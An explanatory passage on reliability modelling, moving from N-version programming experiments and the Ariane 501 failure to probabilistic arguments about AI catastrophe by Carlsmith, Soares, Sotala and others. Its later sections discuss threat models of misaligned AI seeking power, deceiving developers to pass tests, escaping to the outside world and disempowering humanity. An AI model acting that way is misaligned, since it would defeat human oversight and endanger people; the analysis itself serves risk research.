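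The main objection was that the students had not really practised N-version programming. Avizienis described a "casual programming process" and conjectured that stricter rules on development and communication would have removed most of the faults before the final tests. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition of the method. The students' versions also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates.

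They doubted that more testing would remove shared faults. In another study with eight versions, Leveson and Timothy Shimeall had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. This is plausible, since the people who write the tests may overlook the same cases that several programmers overlooked.

The critics also said their own results were different. In a later UCLA study, teams wrote six versions of a flight control program in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. But counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The study reported no failure rates and no test of independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms in detail, so the programs had little room to differ.

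A larger experiment led by NASA did test independence, using 20 programs from four universities. The team, which included Kelly, rejected independence too and described the work in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

Joseph had a better point about what counts as failure. If three versions give three different wrong answers, the voter can detect the disagreement, but Knight and Leveson counted this as a system failure. They answered that a system has failed if it produces no output when one is needed. This is right for an aircraft in flight, but a railway can turn its signals red and stop the trains. For systems with a safe state to fall back on, counting all coincident failures overstates the danger.

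The reply is convincing on the question of independence. A stricter process might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had no data showing that it did.

### Eckhardt and Lee's explanation

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by people who never spoke to each other will tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others.

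Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams that work separately are like two random draws from all the programs that people might write. For any particular input, their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². In use, the input varies, so the overall probability is an average over inputs:

P(both fail) = mean of θ².

The variance of θ is the mean of θ² minus the square of the mean of θ. Rearranging gives

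P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and programs written by completely separate teams will fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose that on 1 per cent of inputs each version fails half the time, and on the rest it never fails. The mean of θ is 0.005, so if failures were independent, both versions would fail with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. But both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is 100 times as high. The difference, 0.002475, is the variance of θ. If one version has failed, the input must be among that 1 per cent, so the other's failure probability rises from 0.005 to 0.5.

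The effect on a vote depends on how the difficulty is spread across inputs. In each row of the table, a single version fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs overall.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Failure probability on hard inputs | Two versions both fail | 2-out-of-3 vote fails | Majority of 11 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.000075 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 | 0.000015 |
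| 1% | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.625% | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.0062 |

In the third row, voting gives no benefit, however many versions take part. In the last row it makes failure more likely, because the crossing point of 0.5 for majority votes applies to each input separately. A version that is right 99.5 per cent of the time overall can be right far less than half the time on the inputs that matter.

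Eckhardt and Lee proved that if θ is at most 0.5 on every input, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single version. But reaching a given reliability may take many more versions than it would if they failed independently. In one of their examples, a version fails on average on two in 10,000 inputs, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of versions to fail. Getting the majority's failure probability below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen.

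More generally, failures can be independent given the input and still be dependent overall, as with safety layers in an organisation that is sometimes under pressure. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to redundant hardware whose failure probability varies with its environment. Showing that two teams never communicated, or that two devices share no parts, therefore doesn't establish that the programs or devices fail independently.

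Engineers can't learn from the model how large the variance is. Estimating θ for even one input would require many programs for the same task, and a real project has only a few. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that engineers can't multiply two failure probabilities of 10⁻³ to get 10⁻⁶ and have to measure the reliability of the pair itself. Measuring it is impractical for the most demanding systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need either.

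### Littlewood and Miller's different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw on the same population of programs, so the same inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input then has one difficulty, θA, for teams using method A and another, θB, for teams using method B. If one team uses each method,

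P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard for each method, and that a program written by that method fails on each of them with probability 0.5 and never fails on the rest. If the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, the versions never fail together, while independent versions would with probability 0.000025. If half of each set is also in the other, both versions fail with probability 0.005 × 0.5² = 0.00125. This is half the figure for two teams using the same method, but still 50 times the figure for independent versions.

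Using different methods helps on average because, for any input, θA² + θB² − 2θAθB equals (θA − θB)², which can't be negative. A pair with one program from each method therefore fails together no more often than the average of the two single-method pairs. It can still fail together more often than a pair using only the better method, if the other method is bad enough. For 2-out-of-3 votes even the average result does not hold, and Littlewood and colleagues note that a trio using different methods can be less reliable than one using a single method.

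There is little evidence that negative covariance occurs in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the Knight and Leveson experiment. They found a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the later review calls that experiment rather contrived. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

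Airbus used independently written programs in the flight controls of the A320, although its case for certification did not rely on them. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication helps them catch mistakes in the requirements, which would otherwise affect every version.

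### Whether voting still paid

On average, voting improved reliability in the experiments. The 1990 reply collects failure rates from three of them. The last column of the table shows how reliable voting would be if the three versions failed independently at the average rate.

| Experiment | Versions written | One version fails | Three-version system fails | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
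| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.0000015 |
| NASA-led | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Kelly | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In Knight and Leveson's data, the average set of three versions, decided by majority vote, failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for the average single version. Voting cut failures by a factor of 19, but would have cut them by a factor of nearly 500 if the versions had failed independently. In the NASA-led experiment, the result was within a factor of about two of what independence would predict, although its data were inconsistent with independence. Kelly's versions were so unreliable that voting could not have helped much in any case. His test inputs were also not random and may have been unusually hard.

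The averages may overstate how much voting would help a particular project. One of Knight and Leveson's versions caused half of all the failures. The median version failed only 97 times, and the average trio was less than three times as reliable. Six versions never failed, so a buyer who picked one of them would have gained nothing from voting. But a buyer can't know in advance which version is the bad one, and voting gives some protection against its failures.

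It is harder to say whether a second version is worth the cost. In an experiment with software built to commercial standards, a second version masked about 70 per cent of the failures that the first would have had alone. Two versions cost up to twice as much as one, and most of these studies did not compare writing a second version with spending the same money on testing or checking a single program. Littlewood and colleagues point out that testing has sharply diminishing returns, so a second version may be the cheaper option once a program is good. Knight and Leveson did not rule out using the method but said it would not be their first choice.

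### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its first flight, the European Space Agency's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measure its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was running on standby as a backup, but they had identical hardware and software.

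The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a whole number, and Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed so much faster that the value became too large to convert. The error made the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit because that unit had already shut down for the same reason.

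The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. If a processor breaks by chance, it makes sense to switch it off and use the other one. But a design fault of this kind disables both units whenever it disables one, so its beta factor is 1 and the backup doesn't help. The board suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates instead of shutting down.

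Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, believing these values could never get too large. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, and had stayed in the software because it had worked well on Ariane 4. Nobody had tested the units with the new rocket's trajectory. The board said such a test would have exposed the fault.

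A separately written program in the standby unit might have saved the rocket if its programmers had protected the conversion. But they would have worked from a specification that left out Ariane 5's trajectory and required the processor to stop after any such error. In a block diagram, a shared specification is in series with all the versions written to it. The remedies in ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* included a critical reappraisal of all the software and a review of how the rocket handles double failures.

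## Arguments about AI catastrophe as sets of conditions, since 2011

Arguments about AI catastrophe often list conditions and then combine their probabilities. In a conjunctive argument for catastrophe, all the conditions must hold, while in a disjunctive one any single condition is enough. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, catastrophe is at most as likely as the least likely condition in the first case, and at least as likely as the most likely condition in the second.

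### Many routes to catastrophe

In 2011 people were already arguing on internet forums about the logical structure of the case for AI risk. One participant agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, could be dangerous in many ways, but disputed the assumptions about AGI that all these dangers depended on. Someone replied that the way to check the structure was to rewrite the argument as a list of conditions that must all hold, each of which may be met in several ways.

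Suppose there are three routes to catastrophe, and each requires a shared assumption to be true and an event of its own to happen. The assumption has a probability of 0.2 and, if it is true, each event happens independently with probability 0.3. At least one event then happens with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.657, or about 0.13. More routes would bring it closer to 0.2 but never above it. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption and treated the routes as independent, each with probability 0.06, would get 0.17 for three routes and 0.22 for four.

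The Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala developed the disjunctive case in more detail. His *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) described four ways in which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans. The four ways can overlap, since an AI that has gradually acquired power might later find a way to make itself much more powerful. Adding up their probabilities would therefore count some futures twice.

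His later book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), covers several routes to dangerous capabilities, several ways for an AI to gain autonomy, and scenarios with one AI or many. In a summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, he objected that most discussion assumed a single story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The objection is fair, because any one detailed story is improbable and refuting it does not refute the others.

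But an AI would presumably need both dangerous capabilities and enough autonomy to use them, so the alternatives on Sotala's lists don't all lead to disaster by themselves. If there were four independent routes to each requirement, and every route had a probability of 0.2, each requirement would be met with probability 0.59. If the two lists were also independent, both requirements would be met with probability 0.35. Adding alternatives raises that probability, but it can't exceed the probability of the less likely requirement.

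### Three layers against extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, start from protections instead of routes. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive to rebuild. Extinction requires all three to fail, so for any particular risk its probability is

p = c × g × e,

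where c is the probability that the catastrophe starts, g is the probability that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the probability that it causes extinction if it becomes global. The layers are in parallel, and the formula is the chain rule, so they don't have to be independent.

Halving any of the three factors halves the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors conclude that planners should compare the factors by how many times a given budget can halve each one, rather than by how many percentage points it can remove. Suppose c is 0.1, g is 0.2 and e is 0.05, so p is 0.001. Reducing g by four percentage points cuts the risk by 20 per cent. The same reduction in c cuts it by 40 per cent, and in e by 80 per cent.

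A factor close to 1 may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large enough budget should cover them all, because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out.

The halving rule assumes that work on one layer leaves the other factors unchanged. Suppose that of every 100 catastrophes that start, 20 become global and 80 are contained. If better prevention stops 50 of those 80 and none of the 20, it halves c. But 20 of the remaining 50 become global, so g doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and the risk of extinction does not change. This could easily happen, since the accidents that are easiest to prevent may also be the easiest to contain.

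Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between layers. They also discuss underlying risk factors, such as bad global governance, that weaken several layers at once.

One of their examples is an AI that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. Prevention fails because nobody foresaw the danger, and response fails because a single improvement in an algorithm has very large effects. Resilience is weaker than it would be against an asteroid, because the AI can anticipate people's plans for survival and act against them. The AI's ability would therefore be a single cause that makes all three layers more likely to fail.

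### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known conjunctive argument for AI catastrophe is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 and that this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

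His argument concerns what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they are strategically aware, meaning they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. In his argument, an APS system is misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend.

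| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
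| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 80 per cent in the second row is the chance of strong incentives to build systems with all three properties, not the chance that anyone will try to build AI that acts on plans. The other 20 per cent is mainly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same work without posing this danger.

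Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40 per cent because a system has to be safe only in the situations it meets. He also expects testing to reveal many problems, and companies to fear lawsuits and regulation. On the fifth premise, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from disempowering everyone.

In a block diagram where the system works if humanity avoids this catastrophe, the six premises are in parallel, because humanity avoids it if any one premise is false. Carlsmith's product, like the one for the three layers, doesn't assume independence.

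The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising the two lowest probabilities from 40 to 60 per cent would increase the result from 5 to nearly 12 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

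The product also leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives are weak, or a system that isn't APS might seek power. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for such cases. He doesn't count catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or in which misaligned AI does damage without seeking power.

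However many more premises Carlsmith adds, the total risk cannot fall below the risk from these omitted routes, just as a redundant system cannot be more reliable than the switch it depends on.

### Soares's list of things that must go right

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought 5 per cent was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he put his own numbers into a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix.

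| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Misaligned systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

In both columns, catastrophe requires every premise to hold, so the difference between 5 and 77 per cent comes entirely from the probabilities. The largest disagreement is over the last premise, where Soares's figure is nearly five times Carlsmith's. Soares expected few cases in which an AI does a trillion dollars of damage without killing everyone, because an AI's abilities could jump past that range quickly. He also doubted that people would learn from a warning, and pointed out that the coronavirus pandemic had not led governments to ban risky research on viruses.

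Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling. But he thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international coordination, and he cited the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He also considered raising the probability of his fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment may overlap more than he had assumed.

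Soares (2022) later argued, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, that survival is the narrow target. He was answering people who, he wrote, kept asking how he could be so confident that humanity would hit the narrow target of catastrophe. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within the lifetimes of people now living above 90 per cent.

His list of things that must go right has three groups. First, the state of the world must allow somebody to use AI to end the danger. This requires a workable plan, a leading organisation that accepts it, and enough time for that organisation to carry it out without governments getting in the way. Second, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, which includes noticing every lethal problem early enough. Third, the organisation that first builds AGI must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure,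 and must keep the technology from leaking.

If survival needs all of these, they form a series system, and one failure is enough for catastrophe. This is what Soares means by calling ruin disjunctive. He doesn't give a probability for each item, so his figure of over 90 per cent is an overall judgment that readers can't check by multiplying.

### Six conditions at 70 per cent

Suppose an argument has six conditions, and each has a probability of 70 per cent if the earlier ones hold. All six then hold with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 12 per cent if catastrophe requires all six conditions, but about 88 per cent if survival requires them all.

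In both cases 70 per cent can look like a moderate estimate for each step, but it expresses a different view depending on whether the six steps are dangerous developments or successes. We can't choose between these views by arithmetic, so the question is whether the listed conditions are actually the ones that decide the outcome.

The product equals the probability of the outcome only if the outcome needs every condition and the conditions together guarantee it. If the conditions guarantee the outcome but it could also happen without some of them, the product is a lower bound. If the outcome needs all of them but might not happen even when they all hold, the product is an upper bound.

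Carlsmith's six premises together imply catastrophe, because the sixth states that the result is one. The product of their probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the risk, as he acknowledges. Soares lists requirements for survival and says the list is incomplete, so multiplying their probabilities would give an upper bound on the chance of survival. A risk of at least 5 per cent and a chance of survival of at most 10 per cent are logically compatible. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how much each list leaves out, and about the probabilities themselves.

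Carlsmith's list does fairly well on the first point. In his replies to Soares, he argued that almost any AI takeover story includes capable systems, very large damage and full disempowerment. The main exceptions he could think of were weak incentives and cases where alignment is easy but people fail anyway, and he doubted that these made up close to half of the risk. Even if they did make up half, his original estimate would only double to about 10 per cent, so leaving them out can't explain most of the difference from 77 per cent.

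Soares's list does worse because several items on it can substitute for each other. He concedes that a good enough technical solution might make good organisations or global coordination unnecessary. Humanity might also avoid the problem, for example by learning to run copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI, though Soares is pessimistic about this.

A commenter on his post, titotal, objected that Soares had also left out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If people can stop it, they may survive even if alignment fails. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar for AI to clear. He cited Go, in which AI went from its first win against a professional to being unbeatable by any human in about a year. That is good evidence that AI can overtake people quickly at one game, but much weaker evidence about a conflict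 in which people control the factories, power plants and armies.

In the 2021 comments, Soares imagined someone arguing that survival until 2070 needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance that all three hold is 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replied that the result depends mostly on whether survival needs all three, since even a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity is certain to survive when all three hold and has a 40 per cent chance otherwise, its overall chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or about 54 per cent rather than 22.5 per cent.

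### The multiple stage fallacy

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's method of breaking a claim into many steps, which he thought tends to produce probabilities that are much too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named this error the multiple stage fallacy.

The standard example is a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and so about a 2 per cent chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75 per cent, whereas Silver's estimates for the last two stages multiplied to at most 25 per cent.

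According to the Alignment Forum's version of the article, 2 per cent may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015, and the mistake was more likely in the later stages. If Trump passed the first four, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances at the remaining two should have been higher.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in 2015 there was a 10 per cent chance that Trump was a very strong candidate, who would pass each stage with probability 0.9. Otherwise he would pass each with probability 0.456, so his average chance of passing a single stage is 0.5, as in Silver's forecast. He then passes all six stages with probability 0.06, nearly four times the 0.016 from multiplying six halves. If he passes the first four, the chance that he is a strong candidate rises from 10 to 63 per cent, and he passes the last two with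 probability 0.59 instead of 0.25.

Soares thought that something similar had happened in Carlsmith's report. People who try to look reasonably uncertain give each step about 50 per cent, so the final probability depends mostly on the number of steps. Six steps give 1.6 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between them.

Soares checked his own numbers for the same effect. His quick estimates came to 69 per cent for the six-premise version and 77 per cent for the three-premise version, and he thought the true probability was higher than either. These are one person's rough guesses, but they suggest that the number of steps can change the answer even for someone watching for the problem. Carlsmith's two versions both came to about 5 per cent, but this is weak evidence against the effect because he had deliberately made them consistent.

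Carlsmith had also rephrased the argument positively, as six ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe, and got 95 per cent. Soares pointed out that this doesn't help, because any one of the six ways is enough for safety. The rephrased argument is the same parallel system with the labels reversed, and if each way has an even chance, the chance of survival is 63 in 64. He recommended comparing a list of what catastrophe needs with a separate list of what survival needs. If the two products don't add up to about 100 per cent, something is wrong with at least one of the lists.

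Carlsmith had discussed the risk of bias in his report. He answered that putting an argument into very few premises can hide how many things it requires, and that some outcomes do need many conditions. In his replies to Soares, he gave the example of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. He thought the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If a hidden factor connects several steps, it should become its own premise, such as "Trump is a very effective campaigner".

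Carlsmith also doubted that every step in his argument shares such a factor. For example, how hard alignment is has no obvious connection with how soon AGI arrives or how well governments respond. But a forecaster's probabilities for the steps can still be connected, because if MIRI's researchers turned out to be right about one step, that would be a reason to trust them more on the others.

Later participants in the debate have questioned whether multiplying stages is a fallacy. The chain rule of probability is always true, so any error must lie in the numbers or in the choice of stages. One of them gave the example of a jar of sweets that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The probability of drawing 100 blue sweets in a row is one third, because once the first is blue, the rest are certain to be blue. Multiplying one third by itself 100 times gives far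 too low a probability, but only because it ignores what the first sweet reveals about the others.

A more general problem is that people dislike giving probabilities close to 1. Suppose the correct probability of some claim is 90 per cent, and someone splits it into 24 steps. The steps then need to average about 99.6 per cent each. Someone who gives each step 95 per cent, because going higher feels overconfident, will get 29 per cent for the whole claim. It is therefore easy to argue against almost any claim by dividing it into enough steps, even without intending to mislead.

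Pessimists can make the same mistake. If someone lists two dozen things that must all go right, gives each a 95 per cent chance and multiplies the chances, survival looks unlikely. Soares raised this objection to his own argument and conceded that humanity's chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances, because a world that solves one of the problems is probably competent enough to solve others. He wrote that no matter how many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

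The six conditions at 70 per cent can illustrate this. Suppose humanity has an even chance of being competent and meets each requirement with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.45 if it isn't. The average is still 0.7, but all six hold with probability

0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.37,

which is three times the 12 per cent for independent conditions. With twenty requirements, the probability is 0.18, compared with less than 0.001 if they were independent.

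Soares remains pessimistic because he gives competence a low probability, citing the American government's handling of the pandemic as evidence. His argument therefore depends much more on that one judgment than on the length of his list. The same arithmetic applies to Carlsmith's six dangerous conditions. If they share a cause, the probability of catastrophe is higher than the product of their overall probabilities, unless the forecaster has already raised the later ones to account for this.

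People still make both the argument and the objection. In a more recent exchange, an optimist divided the case for AI catastrophe into five stages and reached a low overall probability. A critic replied that even a 90 per cent chance of things going wrong at each stage gives only 59 per cent overall, and 80 per cent gives about one in three. The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't an objection by itself, because 59 per cent is the right answer if the five stages are necessary and the probabilities are conditional.

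### Many AI projects

The two forms can also be combined. A simple example on the EA Forum is a disaster that happens if two conditions both hold or if a third one does. One contributor to the forum debate applied this to a series of AGI projects, arguing that each project causes a catastrophe only if four conditions all hold, but that humanity has to survive every project.

For the first project, the contributor estimates a 35 per cent chance that the AI has goals that would give it a reason to take over if it were misaligned, a 25 per cent chance that its developers then fail to align it, a 75 per cent chance that it gets access to the outside world, and an 80 per cent chance that it is powerful enough to succeed. The product is 5.25 per cent. With much more pessimistic figures of 65, 85, 85 and 95 per cent, the product is 45 per cent, so humanity would still be slightly more likely than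 not to survive the first project.

In a block diagram, each project is a parallel group of four protections, and the groups are in series. If N independent projects each cause a catastrophe with probability p, humanity survives them all with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

probability of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Projects | Risk of 1% each | Risk of 5.25% each | Risk of 45% each |
|---|---|---|---|
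| 1 | 1% | 5.25% | 45% |
| 5 | 5% | 24% | 95% |
| 6 | 6% | 28% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The contributor's overall estimate was about 25 per cent, which five or six independent projects would reach if each were as risky as the first. But the contributor expected many more projects than that, and expected their outcomes to be closely related and the risk to fall as developers gained experience and could use aligned AIs to help them.

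If each project's risk stays at 5.25 per cent, catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of projects grows. If the risk instead falls by a fifth with each new project, the probability of catastrophe never exceeds about 23 per cent, even with infinitely many projects. More generally, independent projects leave humanity some chance of surviving indefinitely only if no single project is certain to be fatal and their risks add up to a finite sum. If the Nth project's risk were 5.25 per cent divided by N, the sum would grow without limit, though very slowly, and catastrophe would again become almost certain even though each risk is smaller than the last.

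Dependence between the projects lowers the total risk, because the projects are in series. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard, giving each project a 10 per cent risk, or easy, giving each a 0.5 per cent risk. The average risk per project is still 5.25 per cent, but the total risk from twenty projects falls from 66 per cent to 49 per cent. Surviving the early projects is also some evidence that alignment is easy, and so a reason to expect less danger from the later ones.

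Within each project, dependence has the opposite effect. An AI that is good at deceiving its developers is more likely both to pass their tests and to gain access to the outside world, so protections against it may fail together. A forecaster who assumed independence throughout could underestimate the risk from each project and overestimate how fast that risk adds up across many projects.

As with a long series of parts, the total risk is low only if the risk from each project is very low. Keeping the total to 1 per cent over 100 independent projects requires a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per project. When the total is small, it is roughly the number of projects times the risk from each, so halving the number of projects reduces it about as much as making each project twice as safe. The contributor similarly concluded that it is important both to find alignment methods that keep working on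 more powerful systems and to limit how many groups can build AGI.

All these results depend on what counts as a project. It might be a company, a new model or a single use of a model, and the number of projects could differ by a factor of millions between these definitions. Any of them is acceptable if p refers to the same unit, but a risk estimated for a whole company can't be applied to each model it releases.

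*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a similar mixture without numbers. It distinguishes pathways that begin with misaligned AI, harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competition that pushes developers to deploy too early. For a pathway that runs through a catastrophe, the harm has to spread, and attempts to stop it and recover from it have to fail. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the rest. The pathways can affect each other, for example when competition weakens the safeguards against misuse, so Sienicki and Sienicki don't assume that they are independent or that only one can occur.

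They object to formulas that multiply factors such as capability, autonomy and access for every kind of AI risk, because a zero for any factor would make the whole risk zero. An AI with no autonomy could still help a person cause a disaster, and one without direct access to the outside world could influence it through people who act on its advice. This is a good objection to using a single formula for all pathways, but not to multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps that one pathway requires, since a pathway with an impossible step does have a probability of zero.

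## Four layers that must all fail: the survival-stories estimate, 2025 and 2026

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the risk from AI by listing four ways humanity could survive it. They treat each as a layer in a Swiss cheese model, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. Their critics mostly accept the formula but disagree about which numbers belong in it and whether the list of layers is complete.

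### The four layers

In this model, the case for catastrophe has two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If either of the first two layers holds, the first premise is false, and if either of the other two holds, the second is false.

| Layer | How humanity survives | Main challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI has improved quickly, and a great deal of talent and money is going into improving it further |
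| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful | The whole world would have to agree, although each country and company gains from carrying on |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Resources are scarce and people plan to control AI, so its goals will probably conflict with theirs |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity | More powerful AI needs more reliable safety mechanisms, and there are limits to how reliable people can make them |

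Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny. A world in which AIs hold political power but leave people free in their personal lives would not count as destruction. The estimate covers the next few thousand years.

Every layer is less reliable over such a long period. A shortage of training data might hold AI back for decades, but probably not for millennia. A ban that lasted two centuries and then collapsed would count as a failed layer, even if it gave researchers time to solve other problems.

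Oversight is affected most, because small risks build up. If the risk of a fatal lapse were the same every year, it would have to be about 1 in 4,300 for oversight to have an even chance of lasting 3,000 years, and about 1 in 28,000 for a 90 per cent chance. Oversight is in parallel with the other three layers, but over time it behaves like a long series system, because it has to hold every year.

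The yearly risk could also fall, since people may use AI to make AI safer. Hawthorne and his co-authors answer that safety will not always keep pace. They expect new abilities to appear sometimes before anyone knows how to control them, and enough such periods would eventually be fatal. As with a long series of AI projects, catastrophe is not certain if the dangerous periods stop or the risk from each one falls quickly enough.

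### The product and five forecasters

The probability of destruction is the product of four failure probabilities:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail).

This is the chain rule, so it doesn't require the layers to be independent.

The preprint of *AI Survival Stories* explains the conditions with an analogy. Someone stranded on an island can be rescued by a boat from either of two companies. If both send boats, it hardly matters which company is credited with the rescue. The chance of rescue depends on the chance that the first company sends a boat and the chance that the second sends one if the first doesn't.

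Five imaginary forecasters show how much the result can vary. The first four columns of figures give each layer's chance of success if the earlier layers have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
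| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

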